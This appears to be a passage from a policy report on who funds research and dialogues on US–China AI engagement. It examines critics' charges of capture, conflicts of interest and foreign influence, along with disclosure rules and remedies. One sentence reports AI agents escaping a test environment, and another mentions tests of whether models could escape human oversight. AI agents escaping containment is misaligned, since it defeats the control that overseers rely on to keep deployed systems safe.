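If two coders agreed on 80% of reports but would have agreed on 60% by chance, kappa would be (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, which is only moderate agreement. Blinding would also be imperfect, because a specialist may recognise a colleague's argument without seeing a name. The researchers could ask coders to guess the funder and check whether they did better than chance.

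The study would need data on researchers' views before their grants to separate influence from selection. Suppose, for illustration, that grantees' support for dialogue rose from 7.0 to 7.5 on a ten-point scale after funding, while support among similar researchers without grants rose from 7.0 to 7.3. The grant would account for at most about 0.2 points. If all other China specialists averaged 5.0, a simple comparison would show a gap of 2.5 points, most of which would have existed before the funding.

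Rejected applicants would make the best comparison group, since they also wanted the money and had a project planned. If a funder scores applications, researchers could compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff for funding. They could also ask independent experts to judge the proposals without knowing the funder's decisions. If the funder had rejected sceptics of engagement more often than supporters with equally strong proposals, this would be direct evidence of political selection. Funders could share the applications confidentially, with no names published.

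Almond, Du and Papp's study of university energy centres met some of these conditions. It covered a defined set of centres, and its program scored sentences without information about who had funded them. But it did not include rejected applicants or establish what the centres' authors had thought before the centres received funding.

The small size of the field is another obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, a study would need about 63 independent reports in each of two groups. If each team had written three reports, and the errors in a team's reports had a correlation of 0.5, the study would need twice as many. There may not be that many reports on US–China AI engagement, so a study might detect only a large effect and miss a smaller one that still mattered to policy.

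Changes in funding offer an easier but rougher test. The Oxford China Policy Lab received its first listed money from Moskovitz in 2026, and coders could compare its reports from before and after that grant. Open Philanthropy also gave the Center for AI Safety an "exit grant" of $1,866,559, which it described as enough for about a year of operation. If the centre had been holding back criticism to keep its funder, some of it might appear once there was no further grant to lose. But Washington's policy on China has also changed a great deal over the same period, so a shift in a researcher's views could be a response to policy rather than funding.

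## What critics have charged and what their evidence shows

Critics of these funders have relied on tracing grants, careers and dates. They have not compared funded applicants with rejected ones or asked coders to read reports without knowing who funded them. They make three allegations, each of which needs different proof. Foreign control means that a foreign government paid for someone's advice or directed it. Ideological capture means that donors with one view of AI dominate the advice policymakers hear, so a critic has to look at whom the donors chose and whom they left out. An undisclosed interest is a stake in the outcome that readers did not know about, so a critic has to show both the stake and its concealment. Several critics make two of these allegations at once and treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

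### Ideological capture

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Two computer scientists, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation.

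Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. But Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. This is some of the best evidence of a selection effect that critics have published, because the preference is in the funder's own words. However, the preference was mild and concerned catastrophic risk rather than China.

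Politico also obtained an April 2023 email in which Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. He had already shown it to about 40 congressional staff. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million that month. RAND said that the plan was not final and that its rules prevented funders from influencing its analysis. Alstott had probably settled on the idea before the grant, so the timing fits better with Open Philanthropy funding people who already agreed with it than with the money changing his mind.

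Jacobin, a socialist magazine, made almost the opposite complaint in February 2024. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* charged that think tanks aligned with effective altruism had used their access to the Biden White House to promote a hawkish policy. Its main example was the October 2022 semiconductor export controls, which it suggested CSET had carefully directed. Senior White House officials formerly at CSET had spoken and written about using export rules to slow China's progress in AI.

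Those careers make influence plausible, but officials who already held this view did not need CSET to direct them. Even if CSET alumni designed the controls, that would not show that Open Philanthropy had asked for them. Jacobin and the critics who accuse the same donors of weakening America against China could each be right about particular grants, since the donors have funded both supporters of export controls and organisers of dialogues, but not about the money's overall purpose.

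David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, attacked the donors in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured and cited the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She estimated that these donors had together given more than $1 billion. Open Philanthropy disputed Sacks's account. Weiss-Blatt's map can show that funding is concentrated, but Sacks would also need evidence that these groups caused the public's distrust of AI.

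In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a larger total of $2.879 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient Giving. She combined past and projected sums, so the total does not mean that giving nearly tripled in a year. She also did not separate out work on China. The listed grants to the Safe AI Forum, the Oxford China Policy Lab and Sheehan's project come to about 0.2% of her total, so her figures are little evidence of whether engagement researchers are independent.

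The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, found that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. But the Post put gifts to candidates, AI safety organisations and groups that hide their donors at $611 million, about a tenth of the alleged spending. Coefficient Giving's grants to unrelated causes may account for much of the rest. The $37.8 billion matches Transformer's March estimate of what Anthropic's founders had pledged to charity. If the figure came from there, it covers charitable giving in general. Pixel Envy called the Post's coverage deceptive.

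Wang (2026), writing in the student newspaper *The Stanford Review*, went further and alleged in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that effective altruists had coordinated calls to slow AI. The article began with the disclosure on 21 July by OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that more than 1,200 experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment. Members of Congress introduced two AI bills two days later, and by 28 July 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two non-profits supported the letter. Wang connected the leaders of one, Guidelight AI Standards, to effective altruism through a forum account, a 2016 conference talk, former jobs and political donations. The other, Encode AI, lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters.

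Anyone can check most of these connections, but they do not show premeditation. People who already worried about AI would have reacted quickly to such an incident whether or not anyone had planned a campaign. To show that the reaction was planned, Wang would need messages or drafts from before 21 July. The dates also weaken one of the connections. Wang notes that Longview Philanthropy received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund, but Page Hedley of Guidelight did not become a director at Longview until 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed.

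### Undisclosed interests

Politico also described a possible financial motive. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Raji argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows had a conflict of interest if they worked on laws that could benefit their backers.

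Moskovitz replied that any return on the investment would go back into his philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on rich companies and spare smaller developers, but many experts disputed this. Politico reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked "like picking winners", which counts against the theory that the donors' network promoted licensing for Anthropic's benefit.

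The stake was real, but much of the information about it was public. Horizon named its fellows and their placements on its website. Less was public about the amounts. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows after its first grant of nearly $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The critics had a good case on this narrower point, because a senator's office could not have learned from the website how much Horizon still depended on its first donor.

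Critics have since drawn opposite conclusions from the same ties. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, questioned the independence of organisations that warn about AI's harms. On this view, their closeness to Anthropic explains the warnings. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that closeness to AI companies had left the effective altruism movement unable to oppose them. Both may have found a genuine conflict of interest.

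TNW reported that Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in non-profits. Stretton's objection to Horizon could also apply to these fellows if they work on AI policy.

Investors in Anthropic would usually benefit from restrictions on its Chinese rivals. Anyone who accuses the donors of both serving Anthropic and being too soft on Beijing therefore has to explain why they would fund work that could hurt their investment.

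### Foreign control

In a November 2024 letter to the attorney general about foreign influence on AI policy, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). GovAI was based in Britain, most of its directors were foreign citizens, and it was hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz also cited GovAI's annual report as evidence that its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington.

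These facts show a foreign organisation trying to influence American policy, and GovAI had reported much of this itself. Cruz cited no payment or instruction from the British government. GovAI replied that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. Cruz mentioned China only as the rival that would benefit if the United States adopted European rules. He did not mention GovAI's donors or its connections to people who run dialogues with China, such as Brian Tse.

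Critics objected to the involvement of Chinese experts in April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a 75-minute public discussion in the Capitol on the threat AI poses to humanity. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) lists four speakers: the physicist Max Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger, and two who joined online, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Domino Theory reported that Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter about China.

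Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could do the same (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). Within weeks Trump had met Xi, and Bessent was discussing a protocol with China on powerful AI models.

The discussion also prompted the most ambitious of the foreign-influence investigations. Sam Lyman, head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, told WIRED's *China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) that the event was "such an obvious psyop". Three weeks after it, he published Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Lyman described three channels of influence:

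- Chinese and Russian state media, which had criticised American data centres.
- Non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, which had opposed chip export controls since 2021.
- Foreign charities, chiefly those of the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation, which a British billionaire founded.

Lyman called the Sanders panel the "culmination" of this campaign. He was right that both Chinese speakers had ties to the state. Xue is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet, and chairs an official expert committee on AI governance, and both men often appear in state media. An audience should know this, and engagement researchers raise the same concern about Chinese participants in their own dialogues. But the remarks Lyman quotes from the panel are about cooperation, and he does not quote either man on American data centres. The panel's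 connection to data centres was Sanders, who a month earlier had introduced a bill to halt their construction.

In his Bitcoin Policy Institute report, Lyman also overstates parts of his evidence for Beijing's role. He writes that Xue criticised American chip controls in a Chinese television interview less than three months before the panel, but he dates the interview to February 2025, fourteen months before it. He reports that Delhi police accused the Chinese government of being the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network, but in his conclusion he treats the accusation as a judicial finding.

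The evidence of funding is strongest for Singham, who reportedly gave about $278 million to six American non-profits between 2017 and 2023. It is weaker for Wyss and Oak, and neither is Chinese. The Bitcoin Policy Institute says six foreign-linked charities gave more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, and that a "significant portion" now reaches opponents of data centres. But it cites a total of $39 million from foreign donors to twelve such opponents, about 2% of $2 billion, and that money presumably also paid for the groups' other work.

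None of this money funds engagement research. Singham, Wyss and Oak do not appear among the listed donors to the Safe AI Forum, the Oxford China Policy Lab or Sheehan's project. If Swiss and British donors count as foreign influence, so should Tallinn, who is Estonian, and Minderoo, which is Australian, but Lyman mentions neither. He also overlooks Tegmark, the panel's most visible connection to safety-oriented philanthropy. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Xue's own institute, Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, introduced Tegmark as the founder of FLI, which he started with Tallinn and others. That connection would still not be evidence of Chinese control.

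Specialists who spoke to WIRED doubted that Beijing was directly involved in the American argument over data centres. One was Kyle Chan of Brookings, which runs a dialogue with Tsinghua and so has a stake in US–China contact. *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* points out that the state-media stories covered energy costs and local opposition, which American outlets had already reported on many times. OpenAI found China-linked accounts posting against data centres, but no "meaningful breakout" of their messages. This finding is more credible because OpenAI builds data centres and might have liked to blame foreigners for the opposition. In June, Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) called the evidence for a coordinated Chinese campaign thin.

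The Bitcoin Policy Institute's follow-up, *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, counted 21 campaigns against data centres by the Party for Socialism and Liberation in 14 states and linked them to ten moratoriums. The institute considers the party the political arm of Singham's network. It had already counted at least 54 local moratoriums in May, so most places that passed one apparently did so without the party. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in November 2026. Foreign money could have influenced some of those votes, but opposition this broad is unlikely to depend on it.

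Congress had begun investigating foreign money in non-profits before Lyman's report. In September 2025 Jason Smith, who chaired the House Ways and Means Committee, called the Singham-funded People's Forum a likely propaganda arm of the Chinese Communist Party. His committee held a hearing on foreign influence in February 2026. In April he and John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the tax authorities to examine Singham's network. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, no group in the network had faced foreign-agent charges or lost its tax-exempt status by mid-May.

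Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that the head of an industry-aligned group opposed to data-centre regulation had asked the congressional intelligence committees to investigate. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA, which Lyman lists among Wyss's grantees, replied that corporations blame "outside agitators" when they want to avoid criticism. His reply may be true, but it does not address whether the public should know about Wyss's grants.

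In July, six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026). They took their three main concerns from Lyman, so the letter adds little independent support for those concerns. They also cited OpenAI's findings and press reports of a grand jury investigation into Singham. They asked the department to consider whether organisations that advocate publicly on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. That request is broad enough to affect other researchers, and could cover think tanks that favour the controls.

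None of Cruz, Lyman or the six House members named the Safe AI Forum, IDAIS, Concordia AI or Carnegie. Other critics may have accused IDAIS or Carnegie, but nobody seems to have published a charge about Concordia AI's funding, even though its base in Beijing makes it an obvious target. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that a Concordia AI delegation had briefed OpenAI's staff in San Francisco in October, as the Trump administration considered disclosure rules for American companies that use Chinese models. The apparent lack of a charge is only weak evidence of independence, because critics work largely from grant lists and tax filings, and grant lists show almost nothing about Concordia AI's income.

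### Who backs the critics

Lyman has interests of his own, which he discloses in his biography. He was a senior adviser and chief speechwriter to Bessent, and before that he directed public policy at Riot Platforms, a digital-asset and AI infrastructure company. Michigan Public describes the Bitcoin Policy Institute as mainly an advocate for the crypto industry. Companies that build data centres would benefit if the public saw their opponents as foreign agents. These interests are a reason to check how Lyman interprets the tax filings he cites, though they do not make the filings any less accurate.

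Attacks on AI safety advocates became more systematic in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew a lot of attention to AI risk. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration was by then attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, then sorted them into nine lines of attack on AI safety advocates. Many of the tweets came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry or political groups that oppose regulation. Each line of attack surged just after the resignation.

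Like Wang's rapid sequence of bills and letters, a surge after a famous resignation is weak evidence of coordination. Johnston acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, that a few were on the left, and that well-funded safety groups also deserve scepticism. Because he searched for people making these attacks, his data can show who made them most often, but not whether people with industry ties were more likely to make them than others who post about AI.

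Company filings are stronger evidence. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found in one that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, which campaigns to cut AI regulation, are senior executives at the firm Sacks founded. The filing does not show whether Sacks directs the group. Sacks's supporters could object that Hashim writes for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, but they can check the filing themselves.

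The critics' side has had plenty of money. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But it did not dominate the midterm elections. Gage counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused committees, and $44.4 million of that (61%) came from groups promoting AI safety or populist limits on the industry.

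Business interests can also favour a softer policy towards China. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found that more than a dozen conservative influencers had published suspiciously similar posts against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The similar wording is some evidence of coordination, but not of who organised it or whether anyone paid for it. Chip sellers would have an obvious motive to oppose the bill that has nothing to do with preventing a catastrophe.

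Supporters of engagement, in turn, attribute hawkish research to government and defence money. Li makes this claim in China Focus without citing a source. The Quincy Institute's figures support the part about government money mainly for RAND. Large defence companies gave the fifty think tanks in its data only about $7 million a year in total. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET alone averaged about twice that, and Politico reported that it had also funded the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank that works on AI and defence. Moskovitz's money has been important to both dialogue and competition work, which Li describes as having separate funding.

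## What is disclosed, and what rules require

Much of what outsiders know about this money comes from the donors, some of whom publish more than American law requires. The organisations they fund tend to publish less, and a single report may contain nothing about who paid for it.

### What the funders publish

Open Philanthropy's grant entries usually give the recipient, the sum, the month of the award and a line about its purpose. In April 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $11,510,081 over two years for general support of the think tank IAPS, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025). That is more than six times all the other listed grants in IAPS's own name combined. Including it raises the share of IAPS's listed money provided by Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz from 74% to 96%.

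The entry does not link the money to any paper, because IAPS can spend general support on whatever it likes. This gives the think tank more freedom than a project grant would, but makes it harder for readers to tell what the funder paid for. All 115 entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round also give the purpose as general support, sometimes followed by the name of a project. The Packard Foundation's entries for the Safe AI Forum are more specific and name the dialogues it wanted to support.

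The delay in publishing these records is hard to measure. Good Ventures gives the month of the IAPS award but not the date it posted the entry, and it combines the Safe AI Forum's two grants into one undated total. SFF warns that its list may not yet include its latest recommendations. An outsider could measure the delay by saving a copy of each list every month.

Some of the lists' omissions matter more than the dates. Besides rejected applications, the lists leave out whether a funder suggested the project or read a draft, and which other donors gave on Coefficient Giving's advice.

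### What the institutions promise

Brookings has listed its donors in its annual reports since 1983. Its *Donor guidelines* commit Brookings to naming the funder of a specific report or event in that report or at that event. Brookings reviews every source of money before accepting it and refuses to do proprietary research. For any funder outside the United States, which would include Minderoo, the review covers the funder's record on independent research and human rights. The funder must also accept that Brookings staff will not do anything that would require them to register as foreign agents. Foreign governments typically provide less than 5% of Brookings' total funding.

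Brookings gives its scholars the final say over their research. Its *Acknowledgement and Disclosure Form* (2025) asks outside authors whether anyone else paid for the work they are submitting. Brookings then decides which answers to publish, so an author can disclose outside funding to Brookings without readers learning about it.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace makes equally firm promises about content. Its funding policy, in *Support Carnegie*, bars donors from approving drafts, choosing participants or influencing findings. Carnegie publishes an annual list of donors grouped by gift size, but it commits to less than Brookings does on individual publications, where it says only that project donors "may be acknowledged". According to its *Foundation and Government Giving*, Carnegie takes government money only from "liberal democracies with aligned interests", which presumably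 rules out Chinese government money.

IAPS set out its funding policy while Rethink Priorities was still its fiscal sponsor. Under the policy, it refused money from for-profit organisations and relied entirely on philanthropic organisations and individuals, but it did not name them. Readers therefore could not tell from the policy whether IAPS had many equal donors or depended almost entirely on one, such as Moskovitz.

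Papers from RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center have carried a note naming the centre's philanthropic supporters, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, and stating that donors have no influence over the findings. The Safe AI Forum's donors are publicly known mainly because they list their own grants.

Most of these rules guard against direct censorship, which Egeland and Pelopidas found to be fairly rare. They do much less about selection, in which funders and grantees choose each other because they share an outlook. Carnegie works with donors who "share its institutional goals and mission", which is a sensible way to avoid disputes but also a form of selection.

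### Six publications compared

A busy official is more likely to open one report than to study a think tank's donor policy. Six publications from the field give some idea of what that official would learn about funding. The first is the study of China's AI safety association by Singer and colleagues, which Carnegie published in June 2025, and the second is the Brookings podcast on the dialogue with Tsinghua. Two are IAPS papers: the May 2024 brief on dialogue topics, and a study of Chinese institutions published later that year, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* by Elmgren and Guest (2024). The fifth is the spring 2024 edition of Concordia AI's survey, *The State of AI Safety in China*, by Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024). The last is the version of the dialogue-topics paper that Oxford's AI governance group posted in January 2025, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, by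 Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025).

| Publication and place checked | Funder named? | Sum or purpose given? | Funder's role in the content stated? | Ties to dialogue organisers stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues, Carnegie, top of the web page | No | No | No | No |
| Elmgren and Guest, IAPS, acknowledgements | No | No | No | No, thanks people without giving their employers |
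| IAPS brief on dialogue topics, acknowledgements | No | No | No | No, thanks people without giving their employers |
| Zhou, Ng and Tse, Concordia AI, whole report | No, mentions unnamed companies | Purpose only (consulting fees) | Yes, for those companies | Partly, lists its own advisory work |
| Siddiqui and colleagues, Oxford, landing page | No | No | No | No |
| Brookings podcast, web page with transcript | No, "a diverse array of funders" | No | Only a general line that the views are the authors' own | Yes |

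None of the six publications names a funder in the place checked. The Carnegie and Oxford pages link to full papers, which may include funding statements. Six publications are too few to estimate how common such omissions are across the field.

Concordia AI, which appears on no grant list, gives the fullest account of its interests. It states on a slide headed "Conflicts of interest" that no government or political group funds it, and that companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore have paid it consulting fees unrelated to the report. The slide does not mention foundations, so readers cannot tell who paid for the report.

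The unnamed clients matter because the report assesses Chinese AI companies, any of which could have been a client. Zhou, Ng and Tse did not seem to be protecting these companies, however. They found that DeepSeek's model lacked concrete safety measures, and said Ant Group's claim that 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics was difficult to verify. They also described one committee of China's AI Industry Alliance as the alliance's most active on the safety of advanced AI. The report discloses 28 slides later that Concordia AI held the post of deputy chief expert on that committee.

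The IAPS brief on which subjects people can safely discuss at dialogues thanks Fynn Heide for his input but does not mention that he runs the Safe AI Forum. FAR.AI's profile *Fynn Heide* gives that role. Elmgren and Guest recommended the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as a partner for Western safety institutes, largely because of its international work, including its part in the forum's dialogues. They thanked Saad Siddiqui, also without giving an affiliation, and by 2025 he was working at the forum. Siddiqui's paper recommends subjects for Track II dialogues, but its Oxford landing page gives only the authors' names.

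Carnegie's page also omits two grants that Open Philanthropy made in the same month, $11.5 million to IAPS, where Guest worked, and a second grant for Sheehan's project at Carnegie. A reader would have to search the funder's records to learn of either, whether or not the money paid for the study. Karson Elmgren's page on AI Frontiers lists his work with RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, CSET and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy has funded both the RAND centre and CSET.

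Hass and Edelman talk openly on the podcast about their seven years in the dialogue. The podcast's page does not name Berggruen or Minderoo, but this cannot be for secrecy, because Hass and Kahl had named both in a 2024 Brookings article. The omission might satisfy Brookings's guidelines, since Brookings could argue that these donors paid for the dialogue and not the podcast. But a listener deciding how much to trust two participants' praise for the dialogue would want to know who funds it.

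### What American law requires

American charities have to report their large donors, usually those who give $5,000 or more, to the tax authorities, but they can remove the names from the public copy. Private foundations have to list the grants they make, so Packard has to disclose its support for the Safe AI Forum. An individual who gives directly has no such duty. SFF's list of Tallinn's gifts is therefore largely voluntary, and if he stopped publishing them, much of the evidence on how concentrated the funding is would disappear.

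Tax filings are also slow. With an extension, a charity can file as late as ten and a half months after its financial year ends. If it received a grant in January, the public might not see any record of it for nearly two years. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue, and the first talks had taken place by September, so a filing could easily appear after officials had used the research the grant paid for.

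Witnesses before US House committees must disclose federal grants and contracts related to the hearing, and payments from foreign governments. The rule covers the previous three years and includes money paid to the organisation the witness represents. A RAND researcher might therefore have to list Pentagon contracts. The rule does not cover private donors, so someone from the Safe AI Forum would not have to mention Open Philanthropy.

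Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires American universities to report gifts and contracts from a foreign source once they reach $250,000 in a year. Georgetown would have to report such funding if a foreign foundation paid for CSET's work, but the rule does not cover Open Philanthropy's $101.9 million, which came from American donors. It also does not apply to Oxford or to think tanks such as Brookings.

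The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 covers people who do political work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal, which can be a private foundation as well as a government. Funding alone does not make a recipient an agent, so Minderoo's grants would not make Brookings one. Brookings might become one if Minderoo asked it to press Congress for a particular policy. The law exempts academic work unless it becomes political activity, and research meant to inform policy can come close to that.

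The government has moved in different directions on these rules since the start of 2025:

- In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under the foreign-agent law to conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments. The Justice Department could still use civil enforcement. The House Republicans who wrote to the department in July 2026 wanted it to consider registration for a much wider group.
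- In March 2025 the House passed the DETERRENT Act, which would lower the universities' reporting threshold to $50,000 and remove it altogether for countries such as China. The bill also needs the Senate's approval, and it will lapse in January 2027 without it.
- In April 2025 President Trump ordered stricter enforcement of the existing rule for universities.

All three concern foreign influence, so they would reveal almost nothing more about American philanthropists, who provide most of the listed funding for the younger organisations.

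The Quincy Institute has proposed a broader disclosure law. Non-profits that try to influence policy would have to name every corporate, US government and foreign government donor that gives more than $10,000. The institute also wants stronger rules for witnesses and clearer guidance on what think tanks can do for foreign donors without registering. The proposed law would make defence funding much easier to trace, but it would not cover donations from Moskovitz, Tallinn, Packard or Minderoo, because none of them is a company or a government.

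Extending the law to private donors would be legally risky. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their large donors. The court thought the requirement could deter people from supporting causes, even though California intended to keep the names confidential. A law that published the names would probably be even harder to defend in court.

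### Confidential talks and partners in China

Organisers have good reasons to keep parts of a dialogue secret. IAPS worries that participants could leak information about AI capabilities, either deliberately, to build trust, or accidentally, for instance by describing which research their companies are investing in. It advises participants to share methods of testing whether a model could escape human oversight, but to be much more careful with tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Running a weapons-related test often involves making the model better at the dangerous task, so instructions for the test could help a rival.

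Keeping talks confidential does not require keeping donors secret. A participant can conceal a model's abilities while the organiser names the foundation that funded the meeting, and governments can disown a private meeting whoever financed it. Disclosure is more awkward for Track 1.5 talks, because a serving official may not want the public to know that a foundation with strong views on AI paid for the trip. But the official's possible embarrassment is also a reason for the public to want the information.

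Confidentiality makes it harder to judge whether a dialogue works. IAPS points out that participants might hint at impressive secret projects, which others would struggle to verify during a live discussion. It suggests debriefing people afterwards to find out whether they left with a distorted impression. Outsiders who cannot see a debrief must rely on what participants choose to tell them.

The argument for protecting Chinese partners is stronger. Since 2017 Chinese law has barred organisations on the mainland from taking money from a foreign non-profit unless it has registered with the police or given notice of a temporary activity. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover more kinds of documents and data. A Chinese scholar named alongside an American foundation could face questions even if the foundation had paid only for a flight. Carnegie lets donors remain anonymous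 because of political sensitivities in the regions where it has centres, although its board must approve each case and Carnegie says such cases are rare.

This is a good reason to withhold a Chinese participant's name, but a weaker one for withholding the name of a Western foundation that paid a Western charity. Some foundations already publish that information. SFF listed Tallinn's 2024 grant under the name of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and the forum still held a session in Shanghai the following year. This doesn't prove the disclosure was harmless, because nobody outside the forum knows who declined an invitation. But hiding a donor from the public may not hide it from the Chinese police, who oversee foreign non-profits.

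Concordia AI might run a greater risk than the forum if it named a foreign donor, because its staff work in Beijing. It could instead publish the shares of its income that come from Chinese companies, from foreign foundations and from its largest source. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, already publishes similar figures. Its *Transparency & Accountability* gives the proportion of the panel's money that comes from its three largest funders, along with the proportions from the others. The caption for the three largest funders names four foundations, however, so the reader still has to guess a little.

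### Remedies and what they would cost

A funding statement in every report would be the easiest remedy. In August 2025, IAPS added a note to its web page for Elmgren and Guest's paper, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, pointing readers to their later study with Singer. It could add a sentence about funding just as easily. An organisation funded by general support cannot say which grant paid for which paper, but it could name its largest funders and their share of its budget.

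The funder's name would not be enough. In the earlier illustrative example, a favourable report should raise an official's confidence in engagement from 50% to 75% if nobody had chosen the authors for their sympathy, and to 56% if the funder had. An official who thinks the two cases equally likely should assume that the authors would favour an unsound policy with probability 0.5, the average of 0.3 and 0.7. The official's confidence should then be

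0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

The official could not tell which case applied just by learning that Open Philanthropy paid. The statement would also need to cover who proposed the project, who chose the authors, whether the funder saw a draft, and whether any author or reviewer works for an organisation that runs dialogues. The main drawback is that opponents could quote the statement as a reason to ignore good research. That risk is greatest for organisations that disclose while others don't, so funders could spread it by requiring the same statement from all their grantees.

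Outside review would catch problems that a disclosure statement only alerts readers to. A think tank could send a draft to someone who doubts the value of engagement and publish the review with the report. But few people read Chinese, understand AI policy and have no stake in the field, and they would want to be paid. Review also takes time, and a briefing that arrives a month after a summit has little use. For dialogues, a reviewer could interview participants in confidence and publish only a general judgement. Attending the meetings would give the reviewer better evidence but might make participants speak less freely.

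Mixed funding would reduce dependence but be much harder to achieve. If IAPS capped each funder at a third of its budget, it would have to raise another $23 million from other donors over the same two years to keep all of Open Philanthropy's $11.5 million. That is more than eight times the Safe AI Forum's listed funding. Otherwise, IAPS would have to return money and dismiss staff, so its research would be more independent but it would produce much less. Staff would also spend more time on funding applications, and the new donors might include companies with a commercial interest in chip exports.

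Funders could pay for criticism themselves. If Open Philanthropy had set aside a sum equal to 5% of its IAPS grant, critics would have had about $575,000, nearly as much as its first two-year grant for Sheehan's project. They could have used it to find out whether officials had ever acted on anything they learned from a dialogue. A funder might choose mild critics, though, and cite their work as proof of its open-mindedness. It could avoid this by having the critics chosen by an outside panel that includes people who think the risk of an AI catastrophe is remote.

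A funded critic would still have a reason to please the funder if the grant were renewable. A single nonrenewable grant for four or five years would remove most of that incentive, but the critic would then need another employer, in a field where most of the likely employers depend on the same donors.
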